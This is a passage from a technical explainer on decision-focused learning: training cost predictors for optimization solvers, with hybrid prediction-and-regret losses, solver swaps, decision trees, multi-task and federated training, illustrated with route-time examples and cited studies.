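Integer problems, in which some decisions are yes or no, raise a related difficulty. Training often uses the linear relaxation, which is much faster to solve but allows fractions, while the user needs whole numbers.

Silvestri and colleagues give a small example in which this goes wrong. With particular numbers, it can describe a workshop that decides whether to run a spare machine and how many hours of overtime to buy. The workshop needs 9 hours of overtime without the machine and 1 hour with it. The relaxation also allows half a machine with no overtime. The machine actually costs nothing to run and an hour of overtime costs 1, so the best real plan is to run the machine, at a total cost of 1. If a model predicts costs of 10 for the machine and 1 for an hour, the relaxed solver chooses half a machine, as it would with the true costs, so the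 relaxed regret is zero. At the same predicted costs, the exact solver leaves the machine off, because running it would cost 11 in total and leaving it off would cost 9. The true cost of that plan is 9 instead of 1.

When an hour is predicted at 1, the relaxed regret is zero for any predicted machine cost between $-2$ and 18, but the exact solver decides correctly only if that cost is below 8. Within this range, training on the relaxation gives no incentive to predict a cost below 8 rather than above it.

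A different training target avoids this failure. *Train and Test Tightness of LP Relaxations in Structured Prediction* (2015) studies a loss that compares the relaxed solution with the correct integer answer, not with the relaxed optimum, and shows that this loss equals the loss with an exact solver plus the gap between the relaxed and the exact optimum. Neither part can be negative, so reducing the total to zero also makes the exact solver right. In the workshop, this target would require predicting a machine cost below $-2$, which makes no sense as a cost but leads both solvers to run the machine.

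The same identity suggests that moving from an exact solver to a relaxation is riskier, because exact training does nothing to narrow the gap. In an earlier parsing experiment that the paper cites, the relaxation returned whole-number solutions 92.9% of the time after relaxed training and 83.5% after exact training.

Experiments suggest that decision-focused predictors can tolerate a change of solver on small problems. In *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019), models trained with SPO+ on the relaxation did well on problems that take a few seconds to solve, when an exact solver made the test decisions. For five hard scheduling problems with no known exact solutions, the paper reports regret only on the relaxation. Relaxed training beat two-stage training by that measure, but the workshop example shows why this doesn't establish how good the integer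 schedules would be.

Training on the exact problem can still be better, but it takes longer. *Divide and Learn* (2020) trains directly on exact regret and outperforms both regression and surrogate losses on weighted knapsack problems. On one scheduling problem, a pass through the training data took 20 to 60 minutes with exact training, compared with less than a minute for SPO+ on the relaxation. Giving the relaxed method as much time as the faster exact version did not lower its regret.

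Newer methods replace the solver used in training with a neural network. Zheng, de Nijs and Lam (2026), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection*, train a predictor for routing problems through a frozen network and note that the predictor can feed either the network or a conventional solver. They find that the network is faster and offers a better trade-off between quality and speed. A user who prefers the conventional solver should check the true cost of its routes, because training fitted the predictor to the network.

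### Ties and tolerances

Replacing one exact solver with another is harmless if the problem stays the same and only one decision is optimal under the prediction, because both solvers will return that decision. This holds even if the predictor's outputs are as absurd as $(1, 3, 2)$.

When predicted costs tie, the decision depends on the solver's tie-breaking rule. The prediction $(10, 10, 20)$ has zero regret if the solver always returns the first of several tied routes, but a solver that returns the last one takes B and loses 2 minutes. Ties are more likely when the model rounds its outputs or cuts them off at a limit such as zero. A time limit can also make a single solver return different decisions for the same prediction. Nguyen, Gust and Le (2026) warn in *PolyStepOR* that a time limit alone does not guarantee determinism, which their training method assumes along with fixed tie-breaking.

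Near-ties in the predictions matter when the new solver is less exact than the old one. Solvers often stop once the predicted objective value is within a set tolerance of the best possible. With accurate predictions, a route within 2% of the best predicted time is also within 2% of the best true time. With $(110, 112, 120)$, a 2% tolerance lets the solver return B, which actually takes 20% longer than A. The prediction $(1, 1.2, 2)$ is safe under that tolerance, but not under an absolute tolerance of half a minute. The worst case is a prediction such as $(1, 1.01, 1.02)$, which has zero regret with an exact solver but, under a 2% tolerance, allows route C, which takes 20 minutes when A takes 10.

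### The cheapest test for each change

These tests use the same held-out data as the tests for new constraints.

| Change | What has to be right | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| Toll or fee on some options | Gaps between options, in real units | Regress true gaps on predicted gaps and look for a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 |
| New option with a known cost | Level of the predicted costs | Compare average predicted and true costs for the options the solver now picks |
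| New weight or risk aversion | Scale of the predictions | Solve at the new weight with predicted and with true costs, and compare the true results |
| New penalty for shortfalls | Safety margin inside the outputs | Price the shortfalls and surpluses of the current plans at the new penalty, then try larger and smaller margins |
| Nonlinear term added or changed | Costs of options the solver used to reject | Solve with the true costs and count how often those options enter the plan |
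| One exact solver for another | A single best decision | Count the cases in which the two solvers disagree |
| Approximate solver for an exact one | No compensation for the old solver's errors | Solve a sample both ways and compare true costs, not predicted ones |
| Exact solver for a cruder one | Predicted gaps larger than the tolerance | Solve a sample at the new tolerance and compare true costs |

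When a test fails, the two-stage model is again the first alternative to try. If the solver has changed, the company can also try retraining the predictor through the new solver. If the full problem is too large to solve exactly even once, the company can compare solvers on smaller versions of it. A large loss on the smaller versions is a good reason not to swap solvers, but a small loss is weaker evidence that swapping is safe, because the approximate solver may make different errors at full size.

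## Adding prediction error to the training loss

A company that trains its own predictor can try to prevent these failures instead of testing for them afterwards. The simplest way is a hybrid loss, which adds weighted prediction error to the decision loss:

$$L(\hat c, c) = \ell_{\text{dec}}(\hat c, c) + \alpha\,\lVert \hat c - c \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell_{\text{dec}}$ is regret or a stand-in such as SPO+, and $\alpha$ is the weight on prediction error. With $\alpha = 0$ this is pure decision training, and with a very large $\alpha$ it is practically two-stage training. Kao and colleagues had already fitted linear regressions to a mix of the two errors in 2009, according to *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis, 2020).

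### Fixing what regret leaves open

Suppose again that the predicted times are $s$ times the true ones, so that $\hat c = s\,(10, 12, 20)$. The squared error summed over the three routes is

$$(10^2 + 12^2 + 20^2)(s-1)^2 = 644\,(s-1)^2.$$

Regret is zero for every positive $s$, so the hybrid loss is $\alpha$ times this expression, and its minimum is at $s = 1$ for any positive $\alpha$. Adding $t$ minutes to every route's true time raises the loss by $3\alpha t^2$, so the prediction-error term also removes shifts. Neither correction makes the driver's route worse, because the true times also lead to the best route.

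The argument also applies to random costs. If the model can be any function and the mean cost vector has a single best decision, the mean minimizes expected regret as well as expected squared error. It is the only minimizer of their sum, however small $\alpha$ is.

The size of $\alpha$ still affects how long training takes. Where the decision loss is flat, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 2\eta\alpha$. With a step size of 0.01, reducing the error to a hundredth takes about 230 steps if $\alpha$ is 1 and about 230,000 if it is 0.001. Training that stops as soon as regret stops improving may therefore leave the scale wrong.

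A forecast's wrong scale can matter even when the constraints, objective and solver stay the same, because many companies process forecasts before using them. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) gives the example of a battery that buys power at 5 and sells it at 10, with trading costs of 4. A forecast of 7 and 14 is 1.4 times too high but has zero SPO+ loss, and the battery correctly trades for a profit of 1. If the operator caps all forecasts at 10, the predicted gap shrinks from 7 to 3, which is less than the trading costs, so the battery doesn't trade and misses the profit. The squared error of the original forecast is 20, so a hybrid loss would have penalized it.

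Adding squared error can also correct mistakes caused by the surrogate loss itself. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's example with two optional items, each item costs 2 on average, but a model trained with SPO+ predicts 0 for both, so every decision has the same predicted cost. Adding squared error with a weight of 1 raises both predictions to about 1.75. Any positive weight raises them above zero, so the solver correctly selects neither item.

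Experiments suggest that adding prediction error to the loss often improves accuracy with little or no increase in regret. In *PyEPO*, a software library for these methods, Tang and Khalil (2022) added squared or absolute error to SPO+, PFYL and DBB, with weights from 0.001 to 10. They tested shortest paths, a knapsack with two capacity limits and a tour of 20 stops, using 1,000 noisy training cases and a linear model too simple for the costs. As the weight rose, the squared error of all three methods fell to about that of two-stage regression. The regret of SPO+ and PFYL hardly changed, and that of DBB sometimes improved. Tang and Khalil found that most of the excess error of SPO+ and PFYL on shortest paths came from predictions on the wrong scale, which explains why removing it had so little effect on regret.

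### When accuracy has a price

A trade-off arises when the model cannot be accurate everywhere. In the earlier example with two routes and three traffic levels, the least-squares lines have a mean squared error of 1 and an average regret of a third of a minute. The most accurate lines without regret have an error of 1.25. Under a hybrid of average regret and mean squared error, the two candidates score

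$$\tfrac13 + \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad 1.25\,\alpha.$$

Training produces the lines with the right decisions as long as $\alpha$ is below $4/3$. Just above that value, it switches to the least-squares lines and the driver takes the wrong route again. Once $\alpha$ is below $4/3$, reducing it further has no benefit. Even a tiny positive weight rules out the absurd forecast with an error of 136.

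If SPO+ replaces regret, the lines move gradually as $\alpha$ increases. They keep zero SPO+ loss up to $\alpha = 8/9$, with a squared error of about 1.56. They then move toward the least-squares fit, and the decision at level 1 again becomes wrong at $\alpha = 4/3$.

Bansal and colleagues measured this trade-off on the three problems described earlier, using two decision losses. The first differentiates through a smoothed version of the solver. The second, Shah and colleagues' LODL, tries predictions near each true value, measures how good the resulting decisions are, and fits a quadratic loss to these measurements. The table shows the results of raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 10.

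| Problem | Decision loss | Decision quality | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 resources | Through the solver | 0.61 → 0.62 | 2.89 → 2.41 |
| Best of 50 resources | LODL | 0.96 → −0.95 | 2.88 → 2.29 |
| Advertising budget (errors × 10,000) | Through the solver | 0.91 → 0.81 | 71.7 → 8.09 |
| Advertising budget (errors × 10,000) | LODL | 0.84 → 0.58 | 35.9 → 5.05 |
| Stock portfolio (errors × 10,000) | Through the solver | 0.25 → 0.34 | 8,000 → 5.18 |
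| Stock portfolio (errors × 10,000) | LODL | 0.17 → 0.30 | 55.6 → 4.31 |

In the portfolio problem, adding squared error to the loss improved both the predictions and the decisions. In the budget problem, it removed almost nine tenths of the prediction error from solver-based training, while the decisions kept about three quarters of their advantage over those from accuracy training. Many users would accept that loss in decision quality for much more accurate predictions.

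The resource problem shows how badly a fixed weight can work. Training for accuracy alone gives a line with a slope of −0.5, but good decisions need a positive slope. If the slope is $\theta$, the expected squared error is about $2.29 + (\theta + 0.5)^2/3$. LODL's loss is also quadratic, so adding squared error produces a compromise between the two slopes. As $\alpha$ grows, the compromise slope falls below zero, and decision quality drops from nearly perfect to about as bad as under accuracy training.

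Training through the solver probably avoided this because its loss rises steeply where the slope changes sign, so the slope can approach zero from above without crossing it. The error of 2.41 fits this, since a slope just above zero would give about 2.37. But the average quality of 0.62 combines two kinds of runs. The standard deviation was 0.74, as expected if about four runs in five ended with an upward slope and the rest with a downward one.

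### Choosing the weight

No value of $\alpha$ is right in general, partly because the right value depends on the units. If the driver measures time in seconds instead of minutes, regret becomes 60 times as large but squared error 3,600 times as large, so the threshold of $4/3$ falls to about 0.02. Dividing each term by its value for a two-stage model trained on the same data removes this dependence. In the route example, the two-stage model's regret is a third of a minute and its squared error is 1 minute squared, so the threshold becomes 4 in any unit. An $\alpha$ of 1 then means that a 10% rise in the two-stage model's squared error counts as much as a 10% rise in its regret. If the cost vector mixes quantities of very different sizes, it also helps to divide each component's error by that component's standard deviation, so that the largest one does not dominate.

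The best weight varies widely between problems too. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, tried five fixed mixes on several problems. In a knapsack problem where all items weigh the same, an $\alpha$ between about 9 and 99 gave the lowest regret, 6.3% of the worst possible, compared with 25.8% for accuracy training and 19.0% for pure decision training. In an advertising problem with 500 random click rates added as a distraction, the best $\alpha$ was about 0.01.

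Training updates the model using the gradients of the two losses, which can differ greatly in size even when the losses are about equal in value. In the ordinary advertising problem, Jeon and colleagues found that the gradient of the prediction loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long as that of the decision loss. The two gradients also pointed in partly opposite directions most of the time. When they differ this much, the prediction loss can determine nearly every step.

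A practical way to choose the weight is to compare several:

1. Normalize both terms, then train at $\alpha = 0$ and at powers of ten from 0.001 to 10, with several random seeds each. Include the two-stage model.
2. On validation data, record regret, squared error, and the slope and intercept from regressing outcomes on predictions. Record regret under the constraints that the company expects to face as well.
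3. Among the weights whose regret is close enough to the lowest, pick the largest. The lowest hybrid loss is no guide, because its value depends on $\alpha$ itself.
4. Repeat the measurements for the chosen model on data that played no part in the choice.

The two losses are worth monitoring separately during training, along with the lengths of their gradients and the angle between them. Training should continue until both regret and squared error have leveled off. If regret starts to rise while squared error falls, the model has probably reached the point where lowering one raises the other.

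A training loss that includes squared error can still have a theoretical guarantee about decisions. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) adds squared error with an adjustable weight, partly to stabilize training, and proves that, under its assumptions, minimizing the combined loss drives regret to zero.

### Letting the task weight the errors

TaskMet, the method that Bansal and colleagues propose, needs no $\alpha$. It trains the predictor only on squared error, but lets the decision problem determine which errors count most. The loss is

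$$(\hat c - c)^\top \Lambda(x)\,(\hat c - c),$$

where a second neural network computes the matrix $\Lambda(x)$ from the features. If $\Lambda$ is the identity, this is ordinary squared error. A larger diagonal entry gives more weight to one cost, a larger matrix gives more weight to one case, and the off-diagonal entries penalize combinations of errors.

Training has two levels:

1. The predictor takes 100 steps to reduce the weighted error, with $\Lambda$ fixed.
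2. The algorithm computes how a small change in the predictor would affect the decision loss.
3. It then works out how a small change in $\Lambda$ would change the fitted predictor. At the best fit, the gradient of the weighted error is zero, so the predictor's parameters must move by just enough to keep it at zero.
4. Combining the two results shows how $\Lambda$ affects the decision loss. The algorithm adjusts $\Lambda$ to lower that loss and returns to the first step.

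A flexible model keeps its predictive meaning under this weighting. Let $\bar c$ be the mean cost vector given the features. The expected loss splits into

$$(\hat c - \bar c)^\top \Lambda(x)(\hat c - \bar c) + \mathbb{E}\big[(c - \bar c)^\top \Lambda(x)(c - \bar c) \mid x\big].$$

The cross terms vanish because $c - \bar c$ averages to zero. The second term does not depend on the prediction. If $\Lambda$ is positive definite, the first term is zero at $\hat c = \bar c$ and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the unique best prediction whatever the weights are.

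If $\Lambda$ were only positive semidefinite, some errors could have zero weight. For example, a matrix that penalized only the error in the gap between A and B would not penalize shifting both times by the same amount. Bansal and colleagues therefore add a learned multiple of the identity to $\Lambda$. They warn that bad gradients can still make the matrix collapse, after which the predictions may not recover.

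The weights must also depend only on the features, not on the outcome. LODL fits separate weights for each training case, so they can depend on the outcome. Suppose route A takes 8 minutes on half the mornings with the same features and 16 on the other half. If the 8-minute cases get three times the weight of the 16-minute cases, the prediction with the lowest loss is 10 minutes, although the mean is 12. Some versions of LODL weight overestimates and underestimates differently, which can also move the prediction away from the mean.

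A limited model has no such protection, because the weights decide where it will be inaccurate. In the example with three traffic levels, suppose errors at level 1 get $w$ times the weight of errors at the other two. The fitted time for A at level 1 is then

$$\frac{28 + 11w}{2 + w}.$$

This falls below B's 12 minutes once $w$ exceeds 4. At $w = 4$, the predictions for A are 6, 12 and 18 minutes, and the ordinary mean squared error is 1.5, compared with 1 for equal weights. Increasing $w$ further raises the error without improving any decision. But no choice of positive weights for the three levels can raise the error above 6, because the line still has to fit the observed times.

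Bansal and colleagues write that with their loss the model will "always stay in the original prediction space". This is true in that the model is always fitted to actual outcomes, but that does not ensure accuracy. In the resource problem, TaskMet reached a decision quality of 0.96 with a squared error of 2.89, the same error as pure decision training through the solver. A line with a slope just above zero would have led to the same choices with an error of 2.37, so most of the extra error was unnecessary. The task only required an upward slope, and nothing in the method favors the most accurate upward slope.

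On the other two problems, TaskMet did about as well as solver-based training with an $\alpha$ of 10. Its decision quality was 0.83 on the budget problem and 0.33 on the portfolio problem, with squared errors of 9.74 and 4.69 ten-thousandths. Its main advantage was that it was more reliable on the resource problem, where none of its runs ended with a downward slope.

The learned weights can also show which variables matter for the task. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, and added meaningless variables to the data. TaskMet gave those variables little weight and gave the most weight to the pole's angle, which matters most for keeping it upright.

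### Steering the gradient

Another approach leaves the losses alone and changes how training combines their gradients. Jeon and colleagues first rescale both gradients to length 1, giving the directions $u_{\text{pred}}$ and $u_{\text{dec}}$. They then update the model along

$$a\,u_{\text{pred}} + u_{\text{dec}},$$

rescaled so that its length is the geometric mean of the two original lengths. In one version $a$ is always 1, so the update points halfway between the two gradients. In the other, $a$ starts near 1 and falls toward zero around the 50th pass through the data, so that prediction error guides the model early in training but hardly affects it later.

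Suppose the decision gradient has length 1, the prediction gradient has length 100, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Their sum has a component of $1 - 50 = -49$ along the decision gradient, so a step that reduces the summed loss makes decisions worse. The direction halfway between the two gradients is 60 degrees from each, so a small enough descent step along it reduces both losses. Jeon and colleagues prove that neither version ever conflicts with the decision gradient.

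Their method had the lowest regret in four of five experiments. With the 500 random click rates, regret was 27.8% of the worst possible when $a$ stayed at 1, compared with 33.8% for the best fixed mix and 38.7% for pure decision training. Results varied enough over ten runs that the smaller differences may be due to chance.

These results concern only decisions, and the formula gives reason to doubt that the method restores predictive meaning. As the decision gradient shrinks to zero, the geometric mean and the whole update shrink to zero too. The optimizer Adam, which Jeon and colleagues used, weakens this effect by enlarging small updates, but it cannot enlarge an update of exactly zero. If the predicted times are ten times too long but lead to the right routes, the decision loss is flat and nothing corrects the scale. Jeon and colleagues also prove that the version with $a = 1$ converges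 to a point where no small change improves both losses, but a model with perfect decisions and very inaccurate predictions is also such a point.

Normal injection, which PEAR uses for linear problems, has the same limitation. To the part of the prediction error that affects the decision, $g$, PEAR adds a fraction $\beta$ of the normal part, $n$, rescaled to the length of $g$:

$$g + \beta\,\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert n \rVert}\,n.$$

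In the van example, the prediction $(13, 12, 40)$ is 20 minutes too high for C. A $\beta$ of 0.1 adds a small push toward the correct time for C, but the push weakens as the gap between A and B approaches its correct value, and it stops when the plan is right. If the predictions can change freely, C falls only from 40 to about 39.8 minutes. A hybrid loss with any positive $\alpha$ would eventually bring it to 20.

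In a real model, the injected part can do more than this, because training on one case changes the predictions for others. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for PEAR in all its experiments. On shortest paths with costs of degree 2, PEAR's squared error was 0.01, compared with 0.31 for SPO+. On the knapsack problem at degree 4, it was 12.95, compared with 5.82 for SPO+ and 2.67 for accuracy training. Lee, Jin and Lee acknowledge that PEAR still favors decision quality, which may reduce accuracy.

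### Limiting how far the predictions can move

A company that already has an accurate forecast may prefer to adjust it within fixed limits. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *DFF*, leave the original model unchanged and train a small network to multiply each of its predictions by a factor between $1 - \varepsilon$ and $1 + \varepsilon$:

$$\tilde c_i = \big[(1 - \varepsilon) + 2\varepsilon\,\sigma(h_i(x))\big]\,\hat c_i.$$

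Here $h_i(x)$ is the network's output and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the network with SPO+ therefore cannot move a prediction outside its limits. The original model stays fixed, so gradients don't need to pass through it, and it can be a decision tree or a simulation.

A small change to the prediction may be enough to correct the decision. For $(12.5, 12, 20)$, lowering A and raising B by slightly over 2% each puts A ahead, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 allows the right decision while keeping A at or above about 12.1 minutes.

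The limit on each prediction also limits the total error. The whole vector can move by at most $\varepsilon \lVert \hat c \rVert$, so with $d$ components the root mean squared error can rise by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\hat c\rVert/\sqrt d$. For the three routes with $\varepsilon = 0.03$, that is about 0.46 minutes. Yang and colleagues also show that the cosine similarity between the old and new predictions is at least $\sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}$. These bounds are relative to the original forecast, so they are less useful when that forecast is inaccurate. Because the limit is a percentage, a prediction near zero can hardly change.

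Yang and colleagues tested the method on data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, which divides a subsidy budget among 105 cities according to predicted conversion rates.

| Model | Regret | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast (boosted trees) | 2.54% | 0.45 |
| Neural network trained with SPO+ | 2.40% | 2.04 |
| Original forecast with limited correction | 2.39% | 0.49 |

The corrected forecast matched the SPO+ network's decisions with about a quarter of the network's squared error. When applied to DiDi's simulation model instead, the correction lowered regret from 2.79% to 2.11% and raised squared error by less than 1%. On four synthetic datasets with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the gains were at most 0.11 percentage points.

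In a test of different limits, regret leveled off once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.2, but squared error kept rising. The natural choice is therefore the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which regret levels off. The limit is easier to explain than $\alpha$ to someone who uses the forecasts, since "within 20% of the original forecast" means the same in any units.

### Trees that report averages

Decision trees can be trained for decisions while keeping their outputs meaningful. A tree uses yes-or-no questions about the features to sort cases into groups, called leaves, and gives every case in a leaf the same prediction. The SPO Trees algorithm of Elmachtoub and colleagues chooses the questions to lower regret, but each leaf's prediction is the average cost vector of its training cases.

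Because the objective is linear, solving with this average also gives the best single decision for the leaf, provided there is no tie. Many other vectors would give the same decision, so the vector's meaning comes from the choice to report the average, not from the decision loss.

Leaf averages are in real units and are calibrated on the training data, but they are not necessarily accurate. Elmachtoub and colleagues give an example with two roads whose travel times are $5x + 1.9$ and $(5x + 0.4)^2$, where the feature $x$ is between 0 and 1. The second road is faster until $x$ reaches about 0.28. An SPO Tree with one split divides the cases there and always chooses the faster road. CART, the standard method for training trees for accuracy, splits at 0.62 and chooses the slower road 28% of the time.

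In exchange, the SPO Tree's predictions are less accurate. For all cases above 0.28, it predicts a time of about 14 on the second road, where the true times range from about 3 to 29. Its mean squared error over both roads is about 21, compared with about 9 for CART. A dispatcher could use the 14 as an average over many trips, but not as an estimate for a particular trip.

Leaf averages also help when the constraints change. If a road closes, the average cost vector still gives the best single decision for each leaf under the new constraints. However, the grouping into leaves may no longer suit the problem, because the tree was trained under the old constraints.

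The calibration can weaken because the same data determine both the questions and the averages. Training favors splits in which the chosen route happened to do well, so that route's predicted time tends to be too low. Recomputing the averages on fresh data corrects this without changing the questions, though it may change the decision in some leaves.

The other is averaging over many trees, as SPO Forests do to reduce the effect of chance. Suppose a trip takes 14 minutes if it is both raining and rush hour, 10 if only one is true and 6 if neither is, and that the four combinations are equally common. One tree splits only on rain and correctly predicts an average of 12 minutes when it rains. Another splits only on rush hour and correctly predicts an average of 12 minutes at rush hour. When it rains at rush hour, the forest averages the two and predicts 12 minutes, but the trip takes 14. The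 forest's predictions vary too little even though each tree is calibrated.

Even so, SPO Forests seem to stay much closer to the true costs than neural networks trained with SPO+. In the four synthetic tests by Yang and colleagues, SPO Forests had 2% to 17% more squared error than ordinary random forests. Training neural networks with SPO+ instead of squared error raised their squared error by 58% to 470%. SPO Forests had slightly lower regret than random forests in all four tests.

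Decision-trained trees help most when data are scarce. With 200 training cases on a small road grid, the SPO Trees of Elmachtoub and colleagues had 23% to 27% less regret than CART trees with the same depth limit. With 10,000 cases and six or more levels of questions, CART did about as well because its leaves were small enough for accurate predictions. A company with that much data can use the accuracy-trained tree and avoid the trade-off, although that tree will have more than twice as many leaves to interpret.

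## Training on several optimization problems at once

A squared-error term penalizes wrong predictions directly. Another approach applies the decision loss to several optimization problems that use the same predictions. For example, a company might train its travel-time model on many trips instead of one. An error that is harmless in one problem can change the decision in another, so only errors that are harmless in every training problem go unpenalized.

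### Which errors stay hidden

Suppose the company trains on each pair of routes, as if the remaining route were closed. The prediction $(1, 3, 2)$ has no regret on the two pairs that include A, but it leads to the wrong choice between B and C, as it did when A closed. Zero regret on all three pairs requires the right order, as in $(1, 2, 3)$. A model that orders the routes correctly also leads to the best choice when all three are open, even though it never trained on that problem.

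In general, let $N^{(k)}$ be the normal cone of the truly best decision in problem $k$. Apart from ties, a prediction has zero regret on all $K$ problems only if it lies in

$$N^{(1)} \cap N^{(2)} \cap \dots \cap N^{(K)}.$$

Adding a new problem can shrink this set, but repeating an old one with the same costs cannot. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves the same for the reverse task, inferring costs from observed decisions, where seeing one optimal decision a hundred times rules out no more cost vectors than seeing it once. The paper also gives a condition under which varied decisions determine the costs up to a positive factor.

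In the road grid, training only on trips from the top-left corner to the bottom-right leaves 24 independent shifts hidden. Adding a second problem, trips from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, reduces these to 8 if roads take the same time in both directions. Each remaining shift adds the same amount to all five roads that connect two neighboring columns, or two neighboring rows. Every route for either trip uses exactly one of those five roads, so all travel times change by the same amount. These shifts stay hidden even with other start and end points, as long as drivers never turn back. But if a driver can go around three sides of a square instead of along the fourth, these shifts also affect decisions.

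### Why known costs fix the units

We cannot learn from problems with closures or new destinations that the predictions $(1, 2, 3)$ are not in minutes, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number changes no decision in those problems. To detect the wrong scale, we need problems that also include known quantities, such as tolls or train times.

A single known cost only limits the prediction. If a train takes 11 minutes, zero regret requires a prediction below 11 for A and above 11 for B. Many known costs together determine the prediction exactly. Suppose a route takes $c$ minutes, the model predicts $\hat c$, and the train's time $t$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $T$. The driver chooses wrongly only when $t$ lies between $c$ and $\hat c$, and then loses the difference between $t$ and $c$. The average regret is

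$$\frac{1}{T}\int_c^{\hat c} (t - c)\,dt = \frac{(\hat c - c)^2}{2T}.$$

This is proportional to the squared error. With $T = 30$, predicting 13 minutes for A instead of 10 leads to a wrong choice one time in ten, and each wrong choice loses 1.5 minutes on average, so the average regret is 0.15 minutes. When random tolls are added to one of two routes, the same formula applies to the error in the predicted gap between the routes.

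Squared-error training is therefore equivalent to decision training on one very varied family of problems, which helps explain why accurate predictors work well under new constraints. A company can also use this result directly, because its training data already contain the true cost of every option, so it can calculate the regret for any hypothetical toll, closure or train service.

A limited model still has to trade off some problems against others, but the trade-off can be mild. In the earlier example with three traffic levels, training would produce the wrong decision at level 1 only if the invented train problems (with $T = 30$) had at least about 80 times the weight of the original choice.

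### Multi-task training

Tang and Khalil (2022), in *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, introduced a general method for training on several problems. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model predicts the costs from the features.
2. A solver finds the best decision for each problem, given these predictions.
3. The algorithm calculates a decision loss for each problem and adds the losses up, with a weight $u_t$ for problem $t$.
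4. It updates the model to lower the total.

In one version, all the problems share a single predicted cost vector, as trips on the same road network do. In the other, the problems share features but have different costs, so the neural network has common early layers and separate final layers for each problem.

The weights $u_t$ can all be 1, or the existing method GradNorm can adjust them during training to keep the gradients from different problems similar in size. With equal weights, a problem with large losses, such as a tour of 20 stops, could outweigh a short trip.

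Tang and Khalil tested the shared-cost version on a network of 30 locations, with shortest-path problems between different pairs of locations and tours of 15 to 22 stops. With 100 training cases, GradNorm with a squared-error term gave the best overall results. It had lower regret than training a separate model for each problem, and the separate models also predicted different costs for the same road. Adding squared error consistently improved training with SPO+. Training for accuracy alone gave lower squared error but much higher regret. Increasing the number of problems also reduced regret, especially for the tours.

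With 1,000 training cases, the advantage of training on several problems disappeared. The same happened in the test on terrain maps from the game Warcraft, where the task was to find the quickest path across each map for three species that travel at different speeds. As the data increased, separate models matched the shared one and sometimes outperformed it.

This pattern suggests that the gain came mainly from less overfitting. Fewer hidden errors would not explain the pattern, because more data on a single problem does not remove them. But Tang and Khalil tested every model on the same problems it was trained on, where hidden errors do no harm. The shared model might still have been better on a new trip, even with 1,000 cases.

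### When the problems belong to different organizations

Federated learning allows several organizations, called clients, to train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of data. Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel (2026), in *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints*, studied what happens when the clients also have different optimization problems. They limit how much the SPO+ loss of a single prediction $\hat c$ can differ between two clients. If the clients have the same feasible region, with diameter $D$, but different true costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, the difference is at most

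$$D\,\lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert + 2D\,\lVert \hat c \rVert.$$

If they have the same costs $c$ but different regions, it is at most

$$\delta\,\big(\lVert c - 2\hat c \rVert + \lVert c \rVert\big) + 2(\delta + D)\,\lVert \hat c \rVert.$$

Here $D$ is the smaller of the two diameters, and $\delta$ measures how far apart the regions are after sliding one to match the other as closely as possible. When both the costs and the regions differ, the general bound combines these terms.

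The term $2D\lVert \hat c \rVert$ remains even when the clients are almost identical, and an example with two clients shows why. Each client needs at least one unit in total of two goods, and can buy at most one unit of each. The goods cost 1 and $1 + \varepsilon$ for the first client, and $1 + \varepsilon$ and 1 for the second. The clients should buy different goods, however small $\varepsilon$ is. For the prediction $(1, -1)$, the SPO+ loss is $4 + \varepsilon$ for the first client and 0 for the second.

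The decisions themselves suffer less in this example. With this prediction, both clients buy the second good, and the first client overpays by only $\varepsilon$. For any fixed region, a small change in the true costs can change regret by at most $D$ times the size of that change. The large difference is a property of SPO+ as a training signal, which produces very different updates from clients with almost the same interests.

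The best decision changes more gradually with the costs when the feasible region is curved. On a disc of radius 1, for example, the best decision is $-c/\lVert c \rVert$, which moves only slightly when the costs change slightly. Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel prove tighter bounds for curved regions, which shrink to zero as the clients become alike. Fewer prediction errors also leave regret at zero on a disc. Each point on its edge is the best decision for only one direction of the cost vector, so a prediction with zero regret must have the right direction and can be wrong only in scale.

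Whether a client should join depends on how much data it has and how unusual its problem is. The theoretical guarantee favors the shared model if the reduction in estimation error from extra data exceeds the largest possible gap between the client's expected loss and the group's. Since that gap is hard to calculate, the paper proposes a simple interpolation rule. Each client uses the prediction

$$(1 - \gamma)\,\hat c_{\text{local}} + \gamma\,\hat c_{\text{shared}}$$

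and picks the $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest SPO+ loss on its own validation data. The table shows regret as a percentage for 20 simulated clients, averaged over settings in which their problems were more or less alike. The portfolio problem has a curved region. The last column uses squared error instead of SPO+ to choose $\gamma$.

| Problem | Local | Shared | Mixed | Mixed by squared error |
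|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, mean | 1.21 | 1.37 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Knapsack, 90th percentile | 2.41 | 3.73 | 1.78 | 2.48 |
| Portfolio, mean | 11.54 | 9.84 | 7.84 | 8.89 |
| Portfolio, 90th percentile | 17.19 | 22.00 | 12.69 | 15.72 |

The shared model had lower median regret than local models in both problems, but it was much worse for some clients. Mixing the two prevented many of those bad results. Clients with little data gave the shared model more weight. In the knapsack problem, their average $\gamma$ was 0.67, compared with 0.43 for clients with ten times as much data.

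### Buying electricity in 19 zones

Ziliaskopoulos and Vinel also used 2025 prices from PJM, which manages the electricity grid in 13 US states. In each of 19 zones, a buyer needs between 4 and 12 hours of electricity a day and must choose the hours in advance. The model predicts 24 hourly prices from the weather and the day of the week. They trained it on six months of data and tested it on the rest of the year.

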